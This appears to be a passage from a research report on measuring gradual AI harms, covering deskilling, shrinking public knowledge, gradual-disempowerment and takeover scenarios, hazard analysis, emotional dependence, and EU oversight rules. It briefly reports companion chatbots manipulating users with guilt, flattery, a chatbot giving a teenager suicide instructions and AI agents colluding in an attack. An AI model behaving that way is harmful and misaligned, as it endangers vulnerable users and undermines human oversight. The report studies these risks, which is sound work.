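The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software, and neither group did significantly better or worse after it was removed than before it was introduced. Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors still had the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. A doctor who expects a machine to mark polyps may look around the screen less, then go back to looking around once the machine is gone. An eye-tracking study they cite found that doctors' eyes moved less with the software on.

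The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The researchers describe the doctors as their own controls, but a doctor in training should improve over 17 months anyway. The study had no comparison group of similar trainees who never had the software, so an unchanged score could hide a loss.

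*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with and without the software and reported that training with it improved later performance. But the study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. Okumura and colleagues, whom Pedersen and colleagues cite, found no decline in unaided detection over three years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. Claims that AI is already deskilling doctors in general go well beyond this evidence.

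None of these studies tests the case of the radiologists whose successors could not read a difficult scan. The Polish doctors had learned their skill long before the software arrived and could perhaps recover it, but trainees who have always worked with marks on the screen never learned it in the first place. To find out what happens to those trainees, researchers would have to test them unaided for years and compare them with trainees who learned without the marks.

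The Polish decline took only three months to show, because clinics already counted what doctors found and the software was regularly switched off during the trial. Most professions have no such counts and no regular periods without AI, so if a lawyer always uses AI, there is no record of how well they would read a contract without it.

A developer whose software is always on would see only aided performance, which may be excellent. The developer could ask customers to switch the software off on a few random days each year, where this is safe, and compare results from those days with unaided results from before they bought it.

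### Public knowledge that nobody adds to

Chatbots may also reduce the knowledge that people share publicly. A programmer who asks a chatbot why her code fails gets a private answer. If she had asked on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions, the next person with the same problem could have found the answer. Programmers post far fewer questions there than they did before ChatGPT was released.

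The number of questions was already falling, however, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of chatbots. Suppose a programming site went from 1,000 questions a day to 400, while a similar site on a subject that chatbots handled badly went from 1,000 to 800. The programming site lost 600 questions a day and the other lost 200, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the loss due to chatbots is 400 questions a day.

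A good comparison group is hard to find because people ask chatbots about almost everything. If the second site had lost 100 questions a day to chatbots, the true loss on the programming site would be 500 a day, more than the method estimated. A site in a country where people cannot easily use ChatGPT would be a better comparison, unless they use a local chatbot instead.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of public knowledge. The public loses very little if people stop posting questions that others have already answered many times, but it loses more if they stop posting new problems, such as those with software released last month. Chatbots would also get worse, since developers train them partly on public answers. Researchers therefore need to sort the missing questions by novelty and difficulty as well as count them.

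Wikipedia could decline more slowly, because most of its users only read it. People who read a chatbot's summary of an article don't need to visit Wikipedia, and people who never visit are unlikely to become editors. Page views would then fall first, and the number of active editors might fall years later. Researchers would have to exclude visits by automated programs, because those visits could hide a fall in human readers.

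Old answers and articles would stay online but go out of date, and volunteers who have left may not come back to a site with few readers. A developer can count the programming questions its chatbot answers, but it cannot tell from its logs which ones users would otherwise have asked in public. It could ask a sample of users, and it could also offer to post a solved problem, with the user's consent, where others can find and correct it.

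## Reasoning ahead of the data: scenarios, expert judgement and system hazard analysis

Statistics show a slow loss only after part of it has happened, and some losses are hard to reverse, such as when volunteers leave a website for good. People can also reason about what could go wrong before there is any data. They can argue step by step from how society works now to a possible bad outcome, analyse how a planned product would affect the people around it, or ask a group what harms they foresee.

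### Damage that builds up until a shock

Researchers who discuss existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, usually imagine one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that an accumulation of smaller harms could have the same result. Her argument has four steps:

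1. AI systems cause many limited harms, such as manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and lost jobs.
2. Economic, political and military systems depend on one another, so harm in one spreads to the others.
3. The harms reinforce one another and weaken society's ability to recover.
4. Eventually a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes a collapse that nobody can reverse.

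She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, and people no longer know which news to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust from years of false stories hampers efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Much depends on the claim that society recovers less and less well. Suppose AI adds 5 units of damage to a society every year, and the society collapses when the total reaches 60. If people repair 20 per cent of the existing damage each year, the total levels off at 5 / 0.20 = 25. If they repair only 5 per cent, the same yearly damage pushes the total towards 100, and the society collapses in the eighteenth year.

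*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who would notice the damage and resist. This objection is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries. But she assumes that repair will weaken, without measuring whether it does.

Kasirzadeh answers two other objections herself. One is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but not that they are irreversible, since most economies recovered.

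The other objection is that nobody could track or predict such a complicated process. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for signs that society is nearing a critical threshold. However, she does not try to locate any threshold, so it is hard to say what observation would count against her hypothesis.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to catastrophe that needs no final shock. They argue that people could slowly become unable to command resources or influence what happens to them. Their argument consists of six claims:

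1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces human labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively.
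5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for instance when rich companies influence the law.
6. People could eventually lose so much influence that they could not even meet their basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that being needed gives people influence. They compare the future they fear with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can therefore pay less attention to their citizens. A government that gets 70 per cent of its tax revenue from workers would soon run short of money in a general strike, but it could ignore the strike if AI companies provided 95 per cent.

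This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. People might grow richer while they lost influence, which would make the loss harder to notice. A red team testing an assistant that drafts laws could find every draft excellent and still miss the loss of influence.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents one version of the argument as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. A flowchart makes it easier to see which step to check. So far, US payroll records show employers hiring fewer young people into some occupations exposed to AI, but no widespread job losses.

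One objection is that governments could tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Citizens could lose political influence this way, which is a real danger, but it isn't certain. Retired people in many democracies live largely on public pensions and still have a lot of political influence because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count for less without human officials, police and soldiers, who can refuse orders.

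Others doubt that handing decisions to AI is bad. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online commentary, argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that AI which shared their aims could increase their effective control. In the discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a commenter argues that corrigible AI, roughly AI that people can correct, would solve the problem. Both arguments depend on whose aims the AI serves and who can correct it. An AI that faithfully obeys a company will not protect people if the company gains by cutting them out.

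*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that laws protecting humans after they had lost their economic importance would still need an enforcer. If the enforcer were another AI, people's safety would depend on whether it cared about them. If the rule were built into the AI it restrained, people would be relying on alignment, meaning that the AI shares their goals. This is a good reason to pass protective laws while people still have the power to enforce them.

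People might also notice the change and fight back. Jedlička cites the English textile workers known as Luddites, who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, the United States and China to follow different paths instead of sharing one global decline. Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated some of this, arguing that surveillance could let a state stop protests before they grew, and that countries that limited AI could fall behind those that did not.

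The history supports both sides, because the Luddites resisted but had little lasting success. Jedlička argues convincingly that people would resist losing their influence, but much less convincingly that they would keep it.

### The comparison with social media

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) make a more modest argument about everyday use. On social media, every post a person sees may be acceptable while the feed as a whole shows only a narrow range of views. People's choices affect what they see, which then affects their next choices. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again.

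A chatbot can create a similar loop. It learns something about the user and adapts its answer, and the user's reply affects what it writes next. Li and colleagues think this loop could be tighter than a feed's because a chatbot can write something new for each user, infer meaning from what the user types, remember earlier sessions, and connect what it learns about the user's work, shopping and relationships.

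Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because disasters and single bad answers are easier to see. They conclude that a sample of acceptable answers does not show that a chatbot is safe for long-term use. They are careful not to claim that chatbots harm people, which would need much more evidence.

The comparison with social media is weakest for effects that depend on other people. An audience can reward an outraged post with approval, while most conversations with a chatbot are private. The evidence on whether social media is harmful is also mixed. In a study of adolescents that Li and colleagues cite, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others, and small or absent for the rest. This variation is a good reason not to rely on averages, but it doesn't help a developer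 predict which users a chatbot will harm.

Li and colleagues expect critics to object that long studies are expensive and delay useful products. Their answer is to match the evidence to the product, requiring less for a tool that does one isolated task than for a personal adviser with a memory. This is sensible, but many people use the same general-purpose chatbot for both, and its developer may not know in advance which use will matter most.

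*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes how a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops questioning its advice. Suppose 1 in 100 of a chatbot's recommendations is bad, and a user spots every bad one she checks. At first she checks 90 per cent of them, so she accepts 1 bad recommendation in every 1,000. A year later she checks only 10 per cent and accepts 9 in every 1,000. The chatbot's answers are no worse than before, so testing them again would not reveal the change.

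### Working through a homework assistant

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way to find hazards in a whole system, including the people who use and manage it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because accidents can happen even when every part works as designed. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, who may be a person or a machine, takes actions and receives feedback, but a sensible action can be dangerous if the controller relies on a wrong picture of what is going on.

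Macro-level red teaming also looks beyond the model, but STPA gives analysts a fixed sequence of four steps. The example here is an invented assistant that helps 14-year-olds with algebra homework and always gives correct, clear answers.

The analysts first define the losses they want to prevent, which might include students being unable to solve equations unaided and qualifications no longer showing what students can do. They then look for hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that could lead to a loss. One hazard is that students finish the course with too little practice.

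**Step 2: Draw the control structure.** The analysts record who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Sets when the assistant gives hints or full solutions | Students' ratings and return visits |
| Assistant | Gives a hint or a full solution | Students' questions and ratings |
| Teacher | Sets homework, gives extra lessons, moves to the next topic | Homework marks |

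The table already reveals a problem, because no controller receives feedback on what students can do alone.

**Step 3: Find unsafe control actions.** The analysts consider four ways in which each action could be unsafe.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| A controller does not take a necessary action | The teacher gives no extra lesson to a student who cannot solve equations alone |
| A controller takes an unsafe action | The assistant gives a full solution to a student who has not tried the problem |
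| A controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The teacher moves to the next topic before students can solve equations alone |
| A controller stops too soon or continues too long | The assistant keeps giving full solutions after a student has seen enough examples |

**Step 4: Work out the causal scenarios.** The analysts ask why a controller would act this way. Suppose the average homework mark rises from 65 to 90 after students start using the assistant, while the mark they would get without it falls from 65 to 50. The teacher sees only the 90, concludes that the class has mastered equations, and moves on. The developer sees high ratings and concludes that the assistant is helping. Because students rate full solutions highest, the developer sets the assistant to give more of them.

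The students therefore lose a skill without receiving a faulty answer. A red team that checked the answers would pass the assistant, but an analyst using STPA would find changes that could prevent the loss. The teacher could set a short unaided test every two weeks, and the developer could make the assistant ask for an attempt before it gives a solution.

The analysis shows how the loss could happen, but not how often it does. Students might learn more from clear solutions than they lose by practising less, and only a study of students could settle that. The analysts could also leave something out. For example, if they don't include the parents who used to help with homework, they won't ask what happens when children stop needing their help.

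STPA also works best when the controllers want to prevent the losses. A school and a developer probably would, once they understood the problem. In the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies and governments might benefit from people's loss of influence and so have little reason to act on the analysis.

### Asking people what could go wrong

Analysts can add to their list of losses by consulting more people. In expert elicitation, specialists describe or estimate risks, often separately at first so that the most senior person does not influence the others. They may then read one another's reasons and revise their answers. Participatory methods include people without specialist knowledge, who may recognise everyday consequences that experts overlook.

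In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) used vignettes, which are short invented scenarios, about medical diagnosis and hiring. The vignettes covered five kinds of bias that can enter an AI system, such as representation bias, which occurs when the training data leave out part of the population. The researchers used ChatGPT-4 to turn each bias into a concrete situation and refined the wording through a pilot study with 30 students.

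They combined each situation with four roles, which in hiring were the applicant, disadvantaged groups of applicants, the system's developer and the company. Two fields, five biases and four roles made 40 vignettes.

The judges were ChatGPT-4 and 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying technical subjects. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two vignettes and chose up to two harms per question from a list. For each vignette, the researchers kept every harm that at least half of the judges had chosen. If no harm reached half, they kept the ones chosen most often.

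Unsurprisingly, judges mainly expected patients to suffer worse health and job applicants to lose opportunities. They also identified harms to the people who build the systems, which a developer thinking only about users might miss. For example, 56 per cent thought a hiring system's developer would lose control if an employer used the system in a way its designers had not intended.

The finer patterns are much less certain. Tantalaki and colleagues examined 205 pairings of a bias with a response and highlighted 23 that judges chose more often than expected. About 5 per cent of pairings would pass their threshold by chance, so about ten would have stood out even if the kind of bias had made no difference. Some students also chose technology-facilitated violence for scenarios that contained no violence. The researchers call these results exploratory and recommend larger samples.

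The list of harms is a more serious limitation for studying slow effects on society. The researchers removed the category "social system harms", which includes entrenched inequality and environmental damage, because such harms were too diffuse to trace to particular decisions about the AI system. The judges therefore could not choose the kind of harm that concerns Kasirzadeh or Kulveit and colleagues.

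The judges' backgrounds also matter. Few of the students had worked as a doctor, recruiter or hospital manager, and ChatGPT-4 helped write the scenarios that it then judged. Another 250 computing students would make the percentages more precise, but would probably not reveal many new harms. A few teachers, parents and struggling students might reveal more of the homework assistant's harms.

### Checking predictions against events

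Tantalaki and colleagues cite the fit between their judges' choices and earlier research as support for their results. This is weaker evidence than a comparison with later events, because the judges and the earlier researchers may share mistaken assumptions. Tantalaki and colleagues did not make such a comparison, nor did Kasirzadeh, Kulveit and colleagues, or Li and colleagues.

Some warnings have come true. Hammond and colleagues warned in 2025 that AI agents might collude, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on another company. But one success does not show that a method works, because people may forget the predictions that failed.

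A fair check of a panel's predictions would also count the predicted harms that didn't happen and the harms that the panel missed. Suppose a panel lists 50 harms, and five years later 10 of them have happened, along with 15 that it didn't list. The panel was right about 20 per cent of its list and foresaw 40 per cent of the harms that occurred. Such a check would require the panel to write down in advance what would count as each harm and by what date. For slow effects on society, the check might take decades.

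Some researchers assign probabilities to their scenarios before any such check. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch's estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. There are no past cases from which to calculate this figure, so it can only be a measure of his confidence.

Splitting an argument into claims makes that kind of confidence easier to examine. If someone gives each of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or 26 per cent. With 95 per cent for each claim it is 74 per cent, and with 60 per cent it is 5 per cent. A scenario can therefore be unlikely even when every step sounds plausible. Even if one of these claims is false, though, people could still lose their influence in some other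 way.

A scenario is easier to test if it includes something to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, and how many major company decisions and how much popular culture come from AI systems, as a proportion of the total. They also note that wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of US economic output for over a century. If that share held for another 20 years while AI took over much of the work people do now, their claim that people would lose economic influence would look doubtful. A steady fall would make the claim more credible, though researchers would still have to rule out other causes.

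## Where the evidence agrees and clashes, and how to combine the methods

A developer who must decide this month whether to release a model can't wait 20 years to see whether workers keep their share of the economy. They have to act on several kinds of incomplete evidence, which sometimes seem to contradict one another. Emotional dependence is a good test case because researchers have studied it with nearly every method. A person is emotionally dependent on a chatbot if they rely on it for comfort so much that they can't easily do without it and other parts of their life suffer.

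### What the studies of dependence agree on

People become attached to chatbots and can be upset when they lose one. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, participants grew sadder at parting, and Reddit posts became more negative after Replika and ChatGPT changed. Companion users quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) were upset when a chatbot stopped giving them the attention they were used to. One was sad to be venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". The agreement between the trial and the Reddit posts counts for more because they have different weaknesses. The trial's participants did not choose how warm their chatbot was, while the Reddit users were not in an experiment.

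Emotional use is concentrated in a small group, as Phang and colleagues found in ChatGPT's logs.

Users' approval is a poor guide to what is good for them. People rated Claude's disempowering conversations above average, and most participants who tried three styles of chatbot chose the flattering one. Companion apps may exploit this. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six major apps responded to goodbyes with emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty for leaving. These tactics significantly increased engagement, and a red team could find them in one session by saying goodbye.

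### Where they clash

The results on loneliness are mixed. A two-week break from AI reduced loneliness slightly, while three weeks with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on it. Folk and Dunn found that chatbot use predicted more loneliness on one measure but not on another. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being.

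Measuring loneliness and dependence separately resolves part of this clash. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study of AI companion users that found a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Researchers who asked only about loneliness would count this group as a success.

Regular use is not a reliable sign of dependence. Four weeks after the companion chatbot trial, the comparison group's word games proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

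Average results are harder to reconcile with individual cases. Warm chatbots made no detectable difference to average emotional health over a month, yet families are suing OpenAI over deaths.

### Rare harm, short trials and selection

Both findings can be true if severe harm is rare. Suppose warm chatbots, compared with cold ones, made 1 user in 20 worse by one SD and did not affect anyone else. The average would fall by only 0.05 SD, which the four-week trial could not rule out. The trial does count against the claim that warm chatbots make most users noticeably worse within a month.

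The people at risk may be hard to identify in advance. Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants with weak social ties did not respond to flattery differently from others. A person's circumstances may matter more than their character. In the forum posts that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses, many people described turning to chatbots at vulnerable moments, when they felt they did not have enough support. A developer who screened users when they opened an account could not detect a divorce that happens six months later.

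Trials may also be too short. If that were the main explanation, average effects should grow from week to week. Some did, such as sadness at parting, but the effect of flattery on willingness to ask the chatbot for advice appeared early and held steady. The schedule of sessions probably matters as much as the length of the trial, since short fixed sessions rule out nights like Ben's.

Selection can make surveys exaggerate the harm and deactivation experiments understate it. Selection probably explains part of the link between chatbot use and poor mental health, but it cannot explain a transcript in which a chatbot tells a teenager how to kill himself.

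The explanation that best fits the evidence at present is that harm is rare and use in trials is restricted. Researchers could test this, because the competing explanations predict different results.

| Main explanation | A year-long trial with unrestricted use | Records of badly affected users |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is rare | Small average change, but more people who get much worse | Similar patterns of use or events before the decline |
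| Trials are too short | An average that worsens month by month | A gradual decline after use began |
| Selection | Little difference between the groups | Poor health before use began |

### Combining the methods

*Long-term Measurements*, by Mitchell and colleagues at Google, compares three ways of studying long-term use. Controlled trials isolate causes but are short and artificial. Field studies capture natural use but leave the cause uncertain, and companies hold most of the data. Simulations put nobody in danger but become less realistic as they get longer.

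Unexpected hazards often appear first in case reports, which the comparison does not include as a separate method. Suppose a doctor reports that a patient deteriorated after weeks of talking to a chatbot at night. Analysts could count how many users write for over an hour between two and five in the morning. Researchers could then invite these users to join a trial, show a random half of the participants a suggestion to stop for the night, and ask all of them a month later how they are sleeping. If the suggestion helped, testers could use simulated night-time users to check that each new version of the chatbot still made the suggestion.

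A second study adds little if it has the same weakness as the first. When a survey and a log study both find that heavy users are lonelier, selection could explain both results.

In the next table, "discover" means noticing a hazard, "cause" means confirming that AI produces the harm, and "size" means estimating how much harm there is. The times are rough estimates for a team that already has the participants or data it needs.

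| Method | Accumulative harm | Population-scale harm | Multi-agent harm | Slow societal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and panels | Discover, in weeks | Discover, in weeks | Discover, in weeks | Discover, in weeks |
| Simulation | Discover, in weeks | Discover, in weeks | Discover, and cause within the simulation, in weeks | Discover, in weeks |
| Comparing outputs | No | Discover, and size of the pattern but not of the harm, in days | No | No |
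| Randomised trials | Cause and average size, in months | Cause and size of the effect on individuals, in months | Cause and size, if chance decides which markets get agents, in months | Cause of early steps, such as lost practice, in a year or more |
| Logs | Discover, and size of warning signs, in weeks | Discover, and size of the pattern, in weeks | Discover, if analysts join all the agents' logs, in days | Discover which tasks people hand over, in months |
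| Repeated surveys | Discover, and size of a link but not its cause, in a year | Size of a change in views, in a year | No | Size, in years |
| Case reports | Discover, once someone reports harm | Rarely | Discover, and sometimes cause, in days or weeks | Rarely |
| Public statistics | Rarely, since health records seldom mention chatbots | Size, in years | Size, and cause with a good comparison, in months or years | Discover and size, with partial evidence of cause, in years |

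A developer may replace a model before a trial has confirmed the cause of a harm. A trial of a behaviour, such as a measured level of warmth, stays useful longer than a trial of a named version because testers can measure the same behaviour in the next model.

### A programme for 10 million users

This example and its thresholds are invented. An AI assistant has 10 million weekly users, and its developer wants to give it long-term memory.

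Before release, the safety team red-teams the new version and works through the hazards with teachers, clinicians and users. It also tests the version with simulated users who have long histories, with matched prompts, and with groups of agents that share the new memory. Meanwhile, university researchers run a four-week trial.

The developer then gives users the memory in random order, so the people still waiting show what would have happened without it. For the first four weeks, 100,000 users have the memory, and for the next eight weeks, half of all users do.

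Analysts compare how many people in each group show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which OpenAI estimated at 0.15 per cent of weekly users. With the usual 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and 80 per cent power, the smallest difference they could reliably detect is

2.8 × √[p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the usual rate and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. In the first stage, they could detect a rise from 0.15 to about 0.18 per cent. In the second, they could detect a rise to 0.157 per cent. A small first stage is less sensitive but limits the damage, because a rise that only just escaped notice would affect about 34 extra people in a week. Among all 10 million users, it would affect about 3,400.

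More signs of distress in the logs would not prove harm, because people may confide more in a chatbot that remembers them even if they are no more distressed. In the second stage, researchers therefore also invite 20,000 people from each group to answer a survey. If a quarter reply, they can detect a difference in well-being of about 0.06 standard deviations.

The groups would also be large enough to compare rare psychiatric emergencies, if users let the researchers consult their health records.

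| When | What happens | Who does it | Result and action | Cost in privacy and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks before release | Red teaming, hazard analysis, simulations, matched prompts, group tests | Safety team and outside evaluators | The model stops questioning false beliefs after a long history: retrain it and test again | Ten weeks' delay, no user data |
| During the same ten weeks | Four-week trial with 2,000 paid adults | University researchers | Sadness at parting rises without any gain in well-being: change what the model remembers or how warmly it behaves | No further delay; participants share chats and answers |
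| Weeks 1 to 4 of release | 100,000 random users get the memory | Company analysts | Signs of suicidal intent reach 0.18 per cent: restore the old version | Most users wait; software labels every user's chats |
| Weeks 5 to 12 | Half of all users have the memory; survey of both halves | Company analysts and independent researchers | Well-being is 0.06 SD lower with memory: stop the expansion and run a longer trial | Half of the users wait 12 weeks; survey answers linked to logs with consent |
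| Every quarter afterwards | Counts per user, a survey panel, matched prompts, joint agent logs, review of cases | The same people, with clinicians | A measure worsens twice in a row, or a detailed case reveals a new hazard: investigate and add a test | No delay; lasting records on the panel's volunteers |

The comparison would end after week 12. To study accumulative harm for longer, the developer could pay volunteers and randomly choose which of them wait a year.

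Delaying individuals' access to an AI system does not work for measuring harms that spread between people. If half of a town's school-leavers get the same degree advice from the system, the other half also face overcrowded courses. The developer would have to delay access for whole regions at random, or for whole markets in the case of pricing agents. For slow societal effects, the developer could give economists yearly figures on which tasks people hand over to AI.

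The developer should write down the thresholds in advance and give someone outside the product team the power to stop the release. A threshold agreed beforehand is harder to dismiss than the unease of the testers whom OpenAI overruled.

### What European rules require

Developers of the most advanced models already have some of these duties in the European Union. Under the AI Act, they must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from such models. They can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026 and can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines.

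The part of the code reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. They must also consider other possible risks, and the code's examples include public mental health. Such a risk counts as systemic only if, among other things, it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could argue that emotional dependence fails this test because people were already attached to Replika's much weaker chatbot in 2023. If that argument succeeded, the code's monitoring duties would not cover emotional dependence.

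For the risks they do identify, developers must monitor their models after release. The code suggests methods such as user feedback, incident forms, privacy-preserving analysis of logs and support for independent research, but it does not require a study that follows users over time. It also lists gradually expanding access as a possible safety measure, but does not require developers to choose at random which users get access later. Doing so would take little extra effort and make the monitoring far more informative.

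The reporting rules are more specific. A developer must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to mental or physical health within 15 days. The report must name the model and describe the chain of events, which would fill some of the gaps in incident databases.

The code also divides responsibility within a company into oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). In the invented programme, a board committee would oversee the work, the head of product would own the risk, a risk officer would monitor it, and auditors would check the risk officer's work. To benefit from the code's presumption of compliance, a large company must choose a risk officer who does not also run research or product development.

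Enforcement has so far consisted mainly of requests for information. The AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

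*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents. It also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. A related weakness, according to CSET, is that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must set the criteria in advance.

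### Access to data and shared testing

The code gives independent evaluators access to models, but not to records of how people use them. The Digital Services Act may open some of those records. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. OpenAI will have to pay for a yearly outside audit and let vetted researchers use platform data, and it could be fined up to 6 per cent of its global revenue for breaking the rules, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. It must also assess risks to users' mental well-being, and it has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

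However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night may never search the web, so it is unclear whether researchers could study those conversations. Researchers could still ask users to donate their chat histories, as some projects already do, but donors may differ from other users.

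Schwartz and colleagues propose a larger change, which is to create testing hubs where universities, companies and civil society develop methods together, organisations bring questions, and members of the public take part. The hubs would run field tests with random assignment, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks under partly controlled conditions. Red teams would work alongside these tests so that researchers could check whether a weakness found by attack also appears in ordinary use. The hubs would give researchers a permanent place to run such trials, but the proposal includes no budget. Schwartz and colleagues also concede that even feedback from thousands of people does not automatically reveal effects on democracy or the economy.

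### The case against heavier duties

Long studies are expensive, and a start-up with 10,000 users would need as many participants as a developer with 10 million. Paying 2,000 trial participants what Zhao and colleagues paid would cost about $200,000, before salaries, which the larger developer could easily afford. Heavy testing duties could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. Shared hubs and the code's simpler rules for small firms would help, though a small companion app may be riskier per user than a large general assistant.

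Delaying an update can also harm people. OpenAI estimates that its GPT-5 update improved ChatGPT's replies to signs of emotional reliance. If so, making half of ChatGPT's users wait 12 weeks for it would have given them worse replies in the meantime. Developers should be able to shorten the wait for a safety fix, but some comparison between users with and without the fix is still worthwhile, because a less flattering model can distress people who relied on the old one.

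Surveillance is a stronger objection. To follow users over time, a developer has to keep records of who seemed lonely, deluded or suicidal. Hackers could steal those records, courts could demand them, and users who know the records exist may stop confiding in the chatbot when they most need help.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend techniques such as local differential privacy, which adds random errors to data before it leaves a user's device. In one simple version, the device tosses a coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether the user's chats show a certain sign, and on tails it answers yes or no at random. Each answer reveals little about the user, but analysts can still estimate the overall rate. The random answers make rare signs much harder to track, though. With 5 million users in each group, a rate of 0.15 per cent would have to double before analysts could reliably detect the change.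 Asking a smaller panel for consent is often a better compromise, although it leaves out people who refuse.

False alarms can also hurt individual users. If signs of psychosis or mania were as common as OpenAI estimated, a classifier that missed one case in ten and wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the other users would flag about 16,300 of the assistant's users a week. Six in ten of those flags would be wrong. That accuracy would justify offering a helpline number, but not locking accounts or calling the police.

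A developer that checks 40 measures every quarter should also expect about two of them to show a statistically significant change by chance. If it acts only on changes that a fresh random sample confirms, it can reduce this to about one false alarm every ten quarters, but confirming a change takes time. For signs of suicidal intent, the developer should restore the old version first and check afterwards, because a false alarm would only leave users without the new memory for a few weeks.
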